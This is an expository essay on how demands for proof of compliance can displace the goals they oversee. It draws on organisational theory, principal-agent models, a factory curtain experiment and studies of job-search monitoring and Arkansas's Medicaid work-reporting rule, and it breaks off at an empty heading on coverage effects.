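# When demonstrating compliance to an overseer displaces the goal being overseen

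## What it means for proof of compliance to displace the goal

In the study of organisations, goal displacement means that effort intended for a goal goes instead to the rule, measure or record that was supposed to serve it. The risk arises wherever one party does the work and another checks it.

At a mobile phone factory in southern China, some assembly-line workers had to fit metal covers, each with its own bar-code sticker, onto circuit boards. Under the official method, a worker peeled off one sticker at a time, fitted the cover with both hands, put the board back on its rack, and later took every board out again to scan it. The workers had found it quicker to scan the stickers while they were still on the roll, stick them onto a whole tray of covers, and then fit the covers to the boards. An undercover researcher who learned the job estimated that the stickers went on at least four times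 faster this way. But when a supervisor was hovering and the line was not too busy, the workers went back to the official method, "so we don't get yelled at again", as one of them said. *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) describes many such episodes and reports that lines slowed down under supervision. Management had written the procedure to get phones made, but workers made fewer phones when they had to be seen following it.

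### Why overseers ask for evidence

The supervisor in that story is an overseer, meaning someone who checks the work and can reward or punish. Agencies, inspectors, regulators, boards and the public can also be overseers. Overseers can seldom see directly whether the goal has been met. Nobody can tell by looking at an aircraft on the runway that it will not catch fire, and an overseer who knows only that someone found no job in March can't tell how hard that person searched. So overseers ask for something they can see, such as a log, a plan, a test score or a signed report.

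Overseers have good reason to ask for evidence of compliance. Without it, a careful worker and an idle one can look the same, and the idle one has little incentive to change. Standard economic theory also favours collecting evidence. Prat (2005) notes in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* that Bengt Holmström proved in 1979 that, in the basic model of hidden effort, extra information about a worker never harms the employer. Theories of displacement all drop some assumption behind that result.

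The classic description of how rules turn into ends predates the economics and comes from *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), by the American sociologist Robert Merton. An organisation needs its officials to act reliably, so it trains them to follow rules strictly and promotes those who do. The officials come to value the rules for their own sake, and they apply them even in cases nobody foresaw when the rules were written. In Merton's phrase, "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". His example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. US officials refused Balchen citizenship because his time in Antarctica with Byrd's American expedition had interrupted the required five years of continuous residence. The officials in Merton's account are not lazy or dishonest. They make bad decisions out of the same habits that make the office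 work on ordinary days.

Merton was writing about officials and their rulebooks, but since the early 1980s many more people have had to account for their work to outsiders. *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999; first published 1997) describes an "explosion" of auditing in the United Kingdom and North America, from company accounts to medicine, technology, teaching and the environment. Power attributes this growth to political demands for accountability and control, and argues that organisations reshape themselves so that auditors can check them, often causing unintended harm.

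Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, proposes that auditing keeps growing despite widespread complaints because of the audit trail, the chain of documents by which an outsider can trace a reported figure back to its origin. In this theory, people who produce such trails every day start to treat the figures as plain facts about performance, and they carry the habit into areas where no regulator has asked for it. Critics tend to leave out that accounting can also give standing to values an organisation would easily neglect if nobody recorded them. In one of Power's examples, the cost of caring for a patient was an economist's idea until accountants gave hospitals a way to count it.

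Two well-known "laws" cover the special case in which the proof is a number. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. The psychologist Donald Campbell wrote a year later that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the number, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to track. Both laws describe a measure that becomes less informative, but Campbell's also includes damage to the work being measured, which is more serious.

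Organisations can also protect their work by keeping proof of compliance separate from it. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their offices, programmes and procedures because the surrounding society regards them as proper, and that doing so brings legitimacy and resources whether or not they help. Following them closely would often get in the way, so organisations decouple the formal structure from the daily work, and everyone relies on what Meyer and Rowan call a "logic of confidence and good faith" instead of real inspection. In this original form of decoupling, the organisation adopts a procedure on paper and practice stays the same. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012) added means-end decoupling, in which people carry out the procedure, even faithfully, but it doesn't serve the goal. A useless procedure that everyone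 follows takes up hours every week, whereas an unread plan only takes time to write. The procedure is also harder to spot, because an auditor who checks whether people follow it will find that they do.

### Five forms of displacement

Proof of compliance can displace the goal in several ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For instance, shortening a compliance form saves time but will not stop people from filling it in falsely.

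- Time cost: people spend hours producing evidence that would otherwise have gone to the task.
- Shift to visible work: effort moves from parts of the task the overseer cannot see to parts the overseer can. Researchers found signs of this in a Dutch trial of job-search monitoring.
- Inflated evidence: the record improves more than the thing it records, through coaching, selection or falsification. School test scores are the best-studied case. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 passed answers to a statewide test to geography students in order to raise a performance rating.
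- Distorted judgement: the consequences attached to a finding press the assessor towards the convenient finding. An engineer who knows that one more "unacceptable" will ground a fleet is under this pressure even if nobody mentions it.
- Wrongful failure: someone does what the overseer requires and still pays a penalty for not proving it. A person who works the required hours and loses a benefit because a form went astray has met the goal and failed the check.

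By-product evidence is evidence the work leaves behind anyway, so it takes little extra effort to produce. Made-for-inspection evidence exists only because an overseer asks for it. The phone factory had both. A worker at the end of each line scanned every finished unit into a computer, and the scans added up to a production count. At the front of the line, a whiteboard showed managers the target and the output for each hour. On one line, the worker in charge of the board always wrote 240, sometimes a few minutes before the hour was up and without checking the screen. He explained that a lower figure would have brought managers over to complain, and that the line always met its target by the end of the day.

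By-product evidence can still be abused. Once a bonus depends on the number of scans, someone may scan a unit twice. But it avoids most of the time otherwise spent demonstrating compliance, and faking it usually means interfering with the work itself, which is harder than writing a number on a board.

### When inspection is worth its paperwork

A heavy burden of records does not, on its own, prove that inspection does harm. Suppose a worker spends 24 hours a week on a task when nobody checks, but works 40 hours under inspection, r of them on records. The task then gets 40 − r hours, so inspection helps as long as r is below 16. Spending 10 hours on records leaves 30 for the task, a gain of 6, while spending 20 leaves only 20, a loss of 4.

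The two cases look much alike to the overseer. In both, the worker is busy for 40 hours and the file is full, and the file is even thicker in the case where proof has displaced the goal. Because total hours and page counts can't distinguish the cases, the overseer has to check the hours spent on the task itself or, better still, the result.

The choice of comparison matters too. Inspection with 10 hours of records yields 6 more task hours than no inspection, but 8 fewer than an inspection that gets the same 40 hours of work with only 2 hours of records. So someone defending inspection and someone criticizing the paperwork can both be right about the same workplace.

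The example assumes that records do nothing for the task, which is often untrue. Nurses, for instance, use the previous shift's notes to learn what has happened. If each hour of records is worth a quarter of an hour of task work, 20 hours of records leave the equivalent of 25 task hours, and the loss of 4 hours becomes a gain of 1. The example also assumes that inspection gets the worker to work 16 extra hours. A worker who was already giving 40 hours to the task has no extra hours to add, so every hour of records that does not help the task is a loss.

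### Measured and unmeasured work

The first example involved counting hours and ignoring what went into them. Holmstrom and Milgrom studied jobs with several parts, only some of which the overseer can measure. They asked why so many employers pay a flat wage when they could pay for results. Their answer was that incentive pay makes people work harder but also affects how they divide their attention among their duties. Teachers paid by test scores may neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

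Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing without some attention to these. The builder will work up to a point without a bonus and does not mind how the hours are divided between tasks. If the owner then offers any reward for punctuality, however small, the builder will attend only to punctuality. They prove that the best contract under these conditions is a fixed price with no bonus, even for a builder who does not mind risk.

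In a simplified version with invented numbers, the shift away from unmeasured work is more gradual. A worker divides 36 hours between unmeasured work u and measured work m. The worker values unmeasured work for its own sake, with diminishing returns, and receives a reward of α for each hour of measured work, so the worker maximises 12√u + αm. By moving an hour from unmeasured to measured work, the worker loses about 6/√u in satisfaction and gains α. The worker stops moving hours when the loss equals the gain, at u = 36/α² for any α of 1 or more.

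Now suppose the goal is worth 12√u + 0.5m, so an hour of measured work has some real value, but less than the reward for it. The fourth column of the table shows how the goal's value changes as the reward rises. The last column repeats the calculation for a job in which measured work is worth three times as much.

| Reward α | Unmeasured hours u | Measured hours m | Value if measured work is worth 0.5 an hour | Value if it is worth 1.5 an hour |
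|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 0 | 72 | 72 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 20 | 58 | 78 |
| 2 | 9 | 27 | 49.5 | 76.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 40 | 72 |

In the fourth column, the measured hours rise from 0 to 32 while the value of the whole job falls from 72 to 40. An overseer who saw only m would think the policy had succeeded.

The fall in value depends on three assumptions: total hours are fixed, so time spent on one kind of work is taken from the other; the overseer cannot reward the unmeasured work; and the reward exceeds the true worth of the measured work. If the measured work is worth 1.5 an hour, a reward of 1.5 raises the value from 72 to 78, and only a reward above that can wipe out the gain. Longer hours could also offset the fall, but at a reward of 1.5 and a true worth of 0.5, the worker would need to work 64 hours instead of 36 just to return the value to 72.

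The result can also reverse when the two kinds of work help each other. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's teaching example, whether to reward the measured task at all depends on the sign of B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂. B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much harder effort on one task makes the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes harder as the teacher does more of it. If the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the case for a reward weakens or even vanishes. If they support each other, for example because a class that reads fluently is easier to teach to think, C₁₂ is negative and the case for rewarding basic skills is stronger than it would be if only basic skills mattered. The case for testing therefore depends on whether the measured and unmeasured parts of a particular job compete for the same effort.

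Some evidence suggests that employers behave as the theory predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms, which tended to employ their own sales staff rather than use independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure. This correlation does not show how much work any given measure displaces.

### Seeing actions and seeing results

Prat's model involves no paperwork and no shortage of effort, yet watching experts who want to look able can still do harm. Suppose, using Prat's numbers, that a fund manager must either buy a share or leave it alone. The share is as likely to rise as to fall. Half of all managers are able and half are not, and the manager does not know which kind he is. Each gets a private hunch. An able manager always recognises a share that will rise but can only guess about one that will fall. A poor manager guesses every time. A hunch to buy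 therefore suggests ability, since 3 in 5 of the managers who have it are able, compared with 1 in 3 of those whose hunch is to leave the share alone.

Suppose first that investors see only whether the manager was right. A manager who follows the hunch is right 5 times in 8. Being right raises the investors' opinion of the manager, so following the hunch is also the best way to impress them.

If investors also see the trade, managers stop relying on their hunches. Suppose managers did follow every hunch. Leaving alone a share that then rose would prove a manager poor, because an able one would have foreseen the rise, but buying a share that then fell would prove nothing. A manager with a hunch to leave the share alone would therefore do better to buy it. Managers end up making the same choice whatever they think, and are right only half the time. This distorts their judgement without any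 lying or wasted time. Investors get worse decisions and learn nothing about which managers are able.

The harm appears only when one opinion is much more flattering than the other. If able managers could also recognise a falling share at least three times in four, they could safely follow their hunches in full view, and investors would gain from seeing the trades. Prat also finds that visible results make visible actions safer, because a manager who bluffs is more likely to suffer for it. The danger arises when the overseer sees what people do now but learns only years later, or never, whether it worked.

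Fox and Van Weelden's *Costly transparency* finds that even seeing results can leave the overseer worse off when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other, because it encourages the expert to choose whatever is most likely to be right rather than guard against the more harmful error. Models of this kind also have a large omission, which *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, a study of committees, points out. They have no role for effort, whereas in Holmström's older work on careers people work harder the more the overseer sees. Any real workplace has both effects, and theory cannot determine which is larger.

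Bernstein's factory study is one of the few attempts to test this experimentally. In the first stage, three students born in China worked on the lines as ordinary recruits for a month, and only three managers on the site knew who they were. The students learned the workers' hidden shortcuts and their system of lookouts, who warned when managers were approaching. Bernstein had planned to make the lines more visible in the second stage, but a worker remarked that they would get far more done with curtains all around them, so Bernstein tried curtains instead.

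The factory was running 16 similar lines on two shifts, or 32 line-shifts. Bernstein chose two lines at random, put curtains round them for five months in 2009, and compared their four line-shifts with the other 28. Before the curtains went up, the chosen lines made 216 defect-free units an hour and the others 219. While they were up, the curtained lines averaged 240 and the others 218. The curtained lines therefore gained about 25 units an hour relative to the others, or between 11 and 12 per cent. Other analyses give gains as low as 14.5 units, or about 7 per cent, and all are statistically significant.

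The workers probably did not produce more simply because someone was taking an interest in them. The night shift's output also rose, from 212 to 247, even though that shift believed the curtains were for something the day shift was doing. Pay does not explain the gain either, since the workers earned a flat rate per shift. The workers gave roughly equal credit to being able to fix small problems on the spot, being able to try out ideas before having to defend them, and no longer losing time to interruptions and to hiding things.

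Managers could still see results throughout this experiment, because the computer counted every unit and engineers still came when a line went down. The curtain hid actions but left outcomes visible, as Prat's model favours, although the workers were trying to avoid trouble rather than look clever like Prat's experts. The evidence is strong for that factory but weak beyond it, since only two physical lines had curtains, the product was easy to count, and a faulty data card does little harm. It would be rash to hide the work in an operating theatre from observers on the basis of this experiment.

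### Telling displacement from other failures

Most complaints about paperwork would not count as evidence of displacement. To count, a case must meet three conditions. People must have put more hours, money or attention into demonstrating compliance. The goal must have fared worse than in a fair comparison, such as a control group, an earlier period or a similar place without the demand. And the demand for evidence must have been the cause, rather than a budget cut or change of staff that came at the same time.

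The evidence from the curtained lines is strong on all three points. Workers had posted lookouts and switched to slower methods for show. Output was lower on the open lines than behind the curtains. Bernstein had picked the lines at random, so the difference can be attributed to the curtain. But the curtain also kept out visitors who chatted and fiddled with the parts, so some of the gain is unrelated to proving compliance. Few cases outside factories have evidence this good. Often there are figures for the hours spent on records but none for the goal, and then we know that the records took time but don't know how they affected the goal.

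Two other failures can be mistaken for displacement. One is plain non-compliance. A contractor who never meant to do the work and forges a certificate to hide it has not diverted effort from the goal, because there was no effort to divert. Asking for less evidence would make that contractor's behaviour worse. The other is a badly chosen goal. If a factory sets out to make a million phones that nobody wants and succeeds, its records may be accurate and easy to keep, and its workers may have spent every hour making phones. The factory needs a different goal, and changing how it keeps records will not help.

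## Job-search checks on unemployed people

In most rich countries, people who claim unemployment benefit have to look for work and show that they are looking. Policymakers call these conditions activation requirements. Benefits are meant to make unemployment easier to bear, but they also allow people to search less hard and turn down more offers. The employment office therefore asks for a record of applications and can cut the payments of anyone whose record falls short.

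### What a caseworker can check

Claimants in the United States typically have to contact a set number of employers each week and record whom they contacted, for which job and with what result, according to the US Department of Labor's *Behavioral Interventions to Improve Work Search Among UI Claimants* (2022). Maryland's Department of Labor provides an online log whose entries appear automatically when a claimant files the weekly claim. The strictest states require claimants to contact four or five new employers a week, whether or not any more local firms in their field are hiring, according to *Unemployment Insurance (UI) Work Search Definitions*, a guide by the worker advocacy group NELP.

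A caseworker can verify much of a claimant's reported job search by asking employers whether an application arrived or an agency whether the claimant registered. But many people find work informally, through a friend who mentions that a firm is short of staff or a former colleague who passes on their name. *Job Search Monitoring and Sanctions*, by the Dutch economists van den Berg and van der Klaauw, describes such informal search as "virtually impossible to monitor". Sincerity is also hard to verify, because an application for a job the claimant doesn't want looks much like any other. And because checking costs money, offices usually check only a sample of cases, so some claimants may reasonably decide to risk not complying.

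### A model of visible and invisible search

*Counseling and monitoring of unemployed workers* (van den Berg and van der Klaauw, 2001) models two ways for an unemployed person to look for a job. The office can see formal search, which means answering advertisements and using employment agencies, but not informal search through friends, relatives and other contacts.

The person puts effort s₁ into formal search and s₂ into informal search. Offers arrive at random, at an average rate of λ₁s₁ + λ₂s₂, where each λ is the number of offers that a unit of effort brings. Every offer comes with a wage, and the person accepts it if the wage is above a private minimum, the reservation wage φ. If both channels offer the same range of wages, the rate at which people leave unemployment for work is

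θ = (λ₁s₁ + λ₂s₂) × P(wage > φ).

Each extra hour of job search is more tiring than the one before, and time spent on one kind of search makes the other kind more tiring too. Without checks, a person increases each kind of search until the benefit of doing a little more only equals the added effort.

Now the office sets a minimum for formal search. If the person already does that much, nothing changes. Otherwise formal search rises to the minimum, which brings in more offers. The person is now busier, so informal search usually falls. Being unemployed has also become less attractive, so the person will accept a lower wage, which speeds up the return to work. Overall, θ can rise or fall. Van den Berg and van der Klaauw could easily construct cases in which the requirement kept people out of work for longer, especially when contacts produced more offers than advertisements did.

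The effect depends on the person, as an invented example shows. Suppose an hour of informal search brings 0.02 offers on average and an hour of formal search brings 0.01. The burden of searching rises with the square of total hours, and the reservation wage stays fixed. Someone with good contacts would choose to search informally for 10 hours a week. Someone without contacts would choose to search formally for 5 hours, because each hour brings half as many offers.

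| Formal hours required | Informal hours, person with contacts | Offers a week, person with contacts | Offers a week, person without contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A requirement of 10 hours doubles offers for the person without contacts and halves them for the person with contacts. At 20 hours, the person with contacts is back at 0.20 offers but works twice as long to get them. In all these cases, the office would see formal search go up or stay the same.

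This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask problem, with the employment office as the overseer. Van den Berg and van der Klaauw similarly conclude that even an office that can measure formal search may do better not to require a minimum amount of it. They expect checks to work best for people with few contacts to rely on, such as the long-term unemployed and people looking for work in a recession.

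### The Dutch trial

The trial used to examine these predictions took place in two large Dutch cities. It covered people who started claiming benefits between late August and early December 1998 and whom the benefit office considered the easiest to employ, a group that included over three-quarters of new claimants. An independent agency, which saw only identity numbers, randomly assigned 205 people to monitoring and 189 to a control group. Nobody told the participants they were in an experiment.

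Monitored claimants had a 45-minute meeting within three days of their first payment, then a 20-minute meeting every four weeks for up to six months. The caseworker looked at their application letters and CV, agreed a plan with them, and checked at the next meeting whether they had followed it. A claimant who hadn't followed it could typically lose a tenth of the benefit for two months. In a later survey, 64 of 78 monitored people recalled agreeing on how many applications to make, but only 33 recalled suggestions on how to apply. This suggests the meetings were mostly checks, with a little advice. They took up very little of claimants' time, less than three hours in half a year.

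Both groups also had to submit a weekly written report on their job search, so the trial measures what meetings add to these reports and cannot show the effect of the reports themselves.

By 8 February 1999, 52 per cent of the monitored group and 47 per cent of the control group had found work. After adjusting for personal characteristics and how long each person had been claiming, van den Berg and van der Klaauw estimate that monitoring raised the rate of finding work by about 6 per cent. This is not statistically significant, and the standard error implies a 95 per cent range from about 21 per cent lower to 43 per cent higher. They write in their abstract that the policy does "not affect the exit rate to work", but a trial of this size cannot establish that. They also list several flaws in the experiment, including that a few harder-to-employ people may have remained in the control group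 in one of the cities. They think any bias probably makes monitoring look more effective than it was.

The evidence of a shift in how people searched comes from a postal survey that a third of recipients answered. Only 44 monitored and 48 unmonitored people answered the question about search methods.

| Method used | Monitored | Not monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Public employment office | 39% | 19% |
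| Commercial employment agency | 50% | 38% |
| Job advertisements | 64% | 73% |
| Any formal method | 95% | 83% |
| Unsolicited application letters | 48% | 58% |
| Friends and relatives | 23% | 40% |
| Any informal method | 52% | 79% |

These numbers fit the model, and van den Berg and van der Klaauw conclude that monitoring made people replace informal search with formal search. The fall in the number of informal methods is statistically significant, but the rise in formal methods is not. However, monitored people were less likely to use job advertisements, which count as formal. Unsolicited letters to employers count as informal, although a claimant could easily show a copy to a caseworker. The survey also asked which methods people had used, not how long they had spent on each, so someone who rang one friend counts the same as someone who rang fifty.

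The trial is therefore suggestive evidence that monitoring shifted effort toward visible work. It is weaker evidence that this displaced the goal of getting people into jobs, because monitored people seem to have found jobs at least as fast as unmonitored people.

### Wages and later jobs

The first analysis could not follow people into their new jobs. *Structural Empirical Evaluation of Job Search Monitoring* (van den Berg and van der Klaauw, 2019) adds wage and employment records up to 2004 for 393 of the participants. It extends the model to include later job changes and estimates it from the combined data.

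In the estimated model, monitoring raises the share of people in work within 26 weeks from 66 to 69 per cent. The share of jobs found informally falls from 62 to 48 per cent. Nobody recorded how each person found a job, so these shares depend on the model being right. The survey evidence also looks weaker here than in the first paper. Excluding job advertisements, the monitored group used an average of 0.79 formal methods and the control group used 0.52. The averages for informal methods were 0.79 and 1.00. Neither difference is statistically significant.

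The shift did little damage in this model because formal and informal search were close substitutes, and an extra formal method brought roughly as many offers as an extra informal one. The person in the invented example lost offers because contacts were twice as useful as applications, and the Dutch estimates do not show a gap like that.

Monitored people would also accept somewhat lower pay. In the model, their first weekly wage is €398, compared with €403 without monitoring. But a first job often leads to a better one, and monitored people moved straight from their first job into another significantly faster. About 0.9 per cent did so each week, compared with 0.7 per cent of the control group. When van den Berg and van der Klaauw rule out job changes in the model, monitoring lowers an unemployed person's expected lifetime income by about 4 per cent, but when they allow job changes, monitoring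 raises it by half a per cent. That increase depends on an estimate that monitoring makes people slightly better at finding their next job, and the estimate is indistinguishable from zero. A safer conclusion is that people lose little by taking a worse job first if they can easily change jobs.

They also simulated a much tougher rule that required everyone to use two formal search methods. Under this rule, informal search almost disappears, yet 86 per cent of people find work within 26 weeks. This agrees with the last row of the invented example, where a high enough requirement makes up for the informal search it drives out. But if the office had a one-in-ten chance each week of catching somebody who didn't comply, it would need fines of at least €2,560 to make everyone comply, compared with €256 for the actual Dutch rules.

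### Where checks shortened unemployment

In 1994, the US state of Maryland tested the record-keeping itself by giving groups of claimants different rules. *Effects of Unemployment Insurance Work-Search Requirements* (Klepinger, Johnson and Joesch, 2002) compared the groups. One group had to contact more employers than usual. Another had to contact the usual number, but the office verified the contacts. Each change reduced time on benefit by about a week and saved about $115 per claimant. A compulsory job-search workshop reduced time on benefit by half a week and saved $75 per claimant.

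Neither the extra contacts nor the verification came with additional help, so Klepinger and colleagues attribute the savings to people leaving benefit to avoid the trouble of making and proving those contacts. They think the workshop worked in the same way. Claimants' later employment and earnings did not change, which the researchers take as a sign that people searched harder and did not simply settle for worse jobs. Some people may instead have stopped claiming without finding work any sooner, and a benefit office would count either outcome as a success.

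Another group no longer had to meet the employer-contact requirement. These claimants stayed on benefit longer but earned more afterwards, and Klepinger and colleagues suggest that the extra time let them find more suitable jobs. If they are right, the requirement saved public money but led people to take less suitable jobs. Whether it served its goal depends on whether the goal was to end claims quickly or to get people into good work.

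Switzerland provides stronger evidence for counting applications. Swiss caseworkers set the number of applications each claimant must send every month, and some require more than others. Patrick Arni and Amelie Schiprowski's *Job Search Requirements, Effort Provision and Labor Market Outcomes* (2019) uses the fact that claimants are assigned to strict or lenient caseworkers largely by chance. Each additional application required per month shortened unemployment by about 3 per cent, and reduced how long people's new jobs lasted by only about 0.3 per cent. Wages were unaffected.

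The Swiss result is consistent with the Dutch one, because the Dutch range runs from a sizeable loss to a large gain and easily includes an effect of the Swiss size. The Swiss study used large-scale administrative records, so it could detect effects that a trial with fewer than 400 people would miss.

Other experiments had mixed results. A US study in four states found that stricter monitoring had no significant effect on finding work. In Britain, the Restart programme of the early 1990s called in people who had been unemployed for at least six months and combined checks with help in finding a job, which got them into work faster. Van den Berg and van der Klaauw reviewed these and other experiments and concluded that monitoring works better when it is more intensive and when claimants have worse prospects. One experiment in their review, described in the US Department of Labor's *Evaluation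 of the Impacts of the Washington Alternative Work Search Experiment* (1991), randomly assigned about 10,000 new claimants in Tacoma to four approaches, ranging from no monitoring to intensive early help.

Penalties have a clearer effect than meetings. Two Dutch studies in the same review found that the rate at which people went into work doubled after the office cut their benefit. An average welfare recipient had a 66 per cent chance of finding work within two years if the office never imposed a penalty, and 91 per cent if it imposed one after six months. The increase outlasted the penalty, perhaps because the office watched these people more closely and could punish a second offence more severely. Neither study looked at the quality of the jobs, so some people may have taken any job they could get.

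### When the assessment cannot measure effort

A requirement to search harder can work only if the assessor notices when people do. In Belgium's scheme, which began in 2004, assessors largely failed to notice. The benefit office wrote to people who had been unemployed for more than a year, told them to keep written proof of their search, and said it would interview them eight months later. The letter did not say how much proof would be enough. People who failed the first interview received an action plan. Those who failed a second, four months later, had their benefit cut temporarily, and those who failed a third lost it altogether.

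*Imperfect Monitoring of Job Search* (Cockx, Dejemeppe and colleagues, 2017) studied 903 people aged 25 to 30 in Flanders. It estimates that someone who was looking for work had a 21 per cent chance of failing the first interview, compared with 43 per cent for someone who wasn't. The interviews therefore distinguished people who searched from people who didn't, but poorly. Among those who did search, more effort did not lower the chance of failing. Caseworkers had a lot of discretion. Interviews with caseworkers revealed that some claimants who missed parts of their plan were not penalised, while others who followed their plan still failed.

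People who were searching for work had a 27 per cent chance of failing the second interview and a 36 per cent chance of failing the third, and money was at stake in both. Some of them may not have searched enough, but if effort made no difference to the result, many of these failures were probably wrongful.

The scheme shortened unemployment by about three days, partly because it started late, after most people who could find work had done so. Cockx and colleagues simulated an earlier and stricter version, with a first interview after one month and a penalty for failing it, and the effect grew to eight days. When they also made the assessment respond to effort, it grew to 16. The strict version with the old assessment cost the unemployed about as much as it saved the government, roughly €1,800 a person. With the better assessment, the government saved about €170 more than the unemployed lost.

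The researchers had no data on what people did to find work, so these numbers rely on effort inferred from how quickly people found jobs. The researchers also assumed that a more precise assessment would cost nothing, which they consider plausible for Belgium because uniform guidelines could replace some of the caseworkers' discretion. An earlier analysis of the same data found a much larger effect, an increase of almost nine percentage points in the share of people who found work before the first interview, but that estimate was imprecise.

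### Mutual obligations in Australia

Australia calls its requirements for unemployed claimants mutual obligations, and it has relied heavily on counting job applications. Until 2022, claimants usually had to send 20 a month. Under Workforce Australia, which started in July 2022, most claimants must instead earn up to 100 points a month. An application earns five points, and training or paid work can also earn points, but claimants must still send a minimum number of applications. Private companies and charities under government contract supervise claimants who need more help. A largely automated system can suspend payments when someone misses a requirement.

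An older Australian scheme provides some evidence that such records can work. In the late 1990s, some claimants had to contact a minimum number of employers each fortnight and list them in a Jobseeker Diary. In *Does a Minimum Job Search Requirement Reduce Time on Unemployment Payments?*, Jeff Borland and Yi-Ping Tseng (2007) compared these claimants with similar people who had no diary and found that the diary reduced time on payments. They matched people on recorded characteristics, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Like the Maryland results, it concerns time on benefit and is less informative about the jobs people found.

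A House of Representatives committee was much more critical in *Rebuilding Employment Services*, its November 2023 final report on Workforce Australia. It concluded that Australia no longer had an effective national employment service, and that much of what remained was a system for managing compliance. Employers complained of large numbers of applications from people who were unsuited to the job or did not want it, and who were applying to meet their quota. Staff at the contracted providers said that recording and enforcing requirements took time they could have spent helping people.

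If these accounts are typical, the Australian system has produced inflated evidence of job searching and taken up a lot of claimants' time. Employers also have to read the token applications and may overlook a good candidate among them. But the inquiry relied on submissions and testimony and did not compare similar claimants with and without the requirement, so its evidence doesn't show how many applications were tokens or whether people would have found work faster without them. The committee did not want to abolish mutual obligations, but recommended adapting them to the person and accepting a wider range of activities.

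In 2022, Parliament changed the law to require officials to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling their payments for a missed obligation. In August 2025, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, reported that the automated process had not been updated to match. Between April 2022 and July 2024, when the government paused these cancellations, 964 people lost their payments without the consideration that the law required. Some of them may have had good reasons for missing a requirement, but because nobody asked, the wrongful cancellations cannot be counted.

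### When a search log measures search

A log of job applications is most useful for people who would find work mainly by applying anyway. Someone with few contacts who searches too little will probably find a job faster by sending more applications, and the log will record that improvement. For someone who gets most offers through former colleagues, the log omits the most productive part of the search, and filling it can take time away from that part.

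The number of applications is also a better measure when people have a reason to put effort into each one. In an earlier Dutch experiment, which van den Berg and van der Klaauw discuss, claimants had longer monthly meetings with more help and more monitoring. They sent significantly more applications, but the increase in the rate of finding work was not quite significant. Van den Berg and van der Klaauw suggest that employers may have rejected a disproportionate share of the additional applications. In Switzerland, by contrast, requiring more applications did shorten unemployment. If an office's records show that applications have risen by half but the number of people starting jobs has stayed flat, the extra applications are probably doing more to show compliance than to help people find work.

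Van den Berg and van der Klaauw recommend concentrating checks on people with poor prospects, because checks displace less informal job searching among them. Caseworkers tend to do the opposite. Field research they cite suggests that caseworkers feel sorry for these claimants and use their discretion to spare them penalties. Knowing what a penalty would do to someone distorts a caseworker's judgement by making them less willing to find fault. Sparing these claimants may often be kind, but it leaves the strictest checks for the people least likely to benefit from them.

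## Reporting work hours to keep Medicaid in Arkansas

Medicaid is public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. The federal government and the states fund it jointly, and each state runs its own version. Since 2014, states have been able to extend it to most adults with incomes up to 138 per cent of the official poverty level, which in 2017 meant about $16,600 for a single person. Arkansas did so at once, mostly by buying private insurance plans for the people who qualified. In June 2018 it became the first state to require some of them to work, and to prove it, to stay insured. An Arkansan who failed to prove a month's work could lose access to a doctor, rather than the part of an income that people lose when they fail to prove a job search.

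### The 2018 rule

The rule applied at first to enrollees aged 30 to 49. Each month they had to do 80 hours of paid work, job training, community service or another approved activity, and report it to the state. The rule exempted pregnant women, people with disabilities or serious medical conditions, full-time students, people caring for a child or another member of the household, and people in treatment for substance abuse. Anyone who failed to comply or report for any three months in a calendar year, consecutive or not, lost coverage and could not reapply until the next calendar year.

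State officials first checked their existing records for proof of work or disability. *Medicaid Work Requirements* (Sommers, Goldman and colleagues, 2019), the main study of the rule's first six months, found that this spared two-thirds of enrollees from reporting. The rest had to report through a website. The Los Angeles Times, in *Arkansas’ Medicaid work requirement left people uninsured without boosting employment*, reported that the site closed at 9 p.m. each day, that a fifth of enrollees had no internet access and that another fifth had no fast broadband. By the time officials added a telephone option in December 2018, nearly 17,000 people had lost coverage.

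### How someone with a job could fail

A hypothetical enrollee, a 35-year-old woman, cleans houses for 25 hours a week. Her customers pay her in cash, so no employer sends the state a record of her wages and the automatic check finds nothing. The state sends her a letter telling her to report her activities online. In September she works about 108 hours, well over the 80 she needs. She has a phone but no computer, and when she borrows her sister's laptop one evening, the site has already closed. She also isn't sure whether cleaning for private customers counts. The state records September as a month of non-compliance. If the same thing happens in October and November, she loses her insurance even though she worked more than enough hours in all three months.

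Occasional slips add up when people have to report every month. If a person has a chance q of failing to report in any month, and the months are independent, the chance of three or more failures in a year is

1 − (1 − q)¹² − 12q(1 − q)¹¹ − 66q²(1 − q)¹⁰.

Someone who fails to get a report through one month in twenty has a 2 per cent chance of losing coverage within the year, regardless of how many hours they work. The chance rises to 11 per cent at one month in ten and 44 per cent at one in five.

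Axios' *Medicaid work rules revive fears of coverage losses in Arkansas* (2025) describes a graduate student working for Uber who lost Medicaid because he didn't meet the reporting requirements. He went without medication and did not finish his degree. In the survey by Sommers and colleagues, a third of enrollees in the target age group had heard nothing about the rule, and only about half of the people the state had told to report were doing so regularly. The most common reason for not reporting, given by 22 people, was a belief that they didn't meet the requirement. According to their other answers, all 22 did.

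### Effects on coverage

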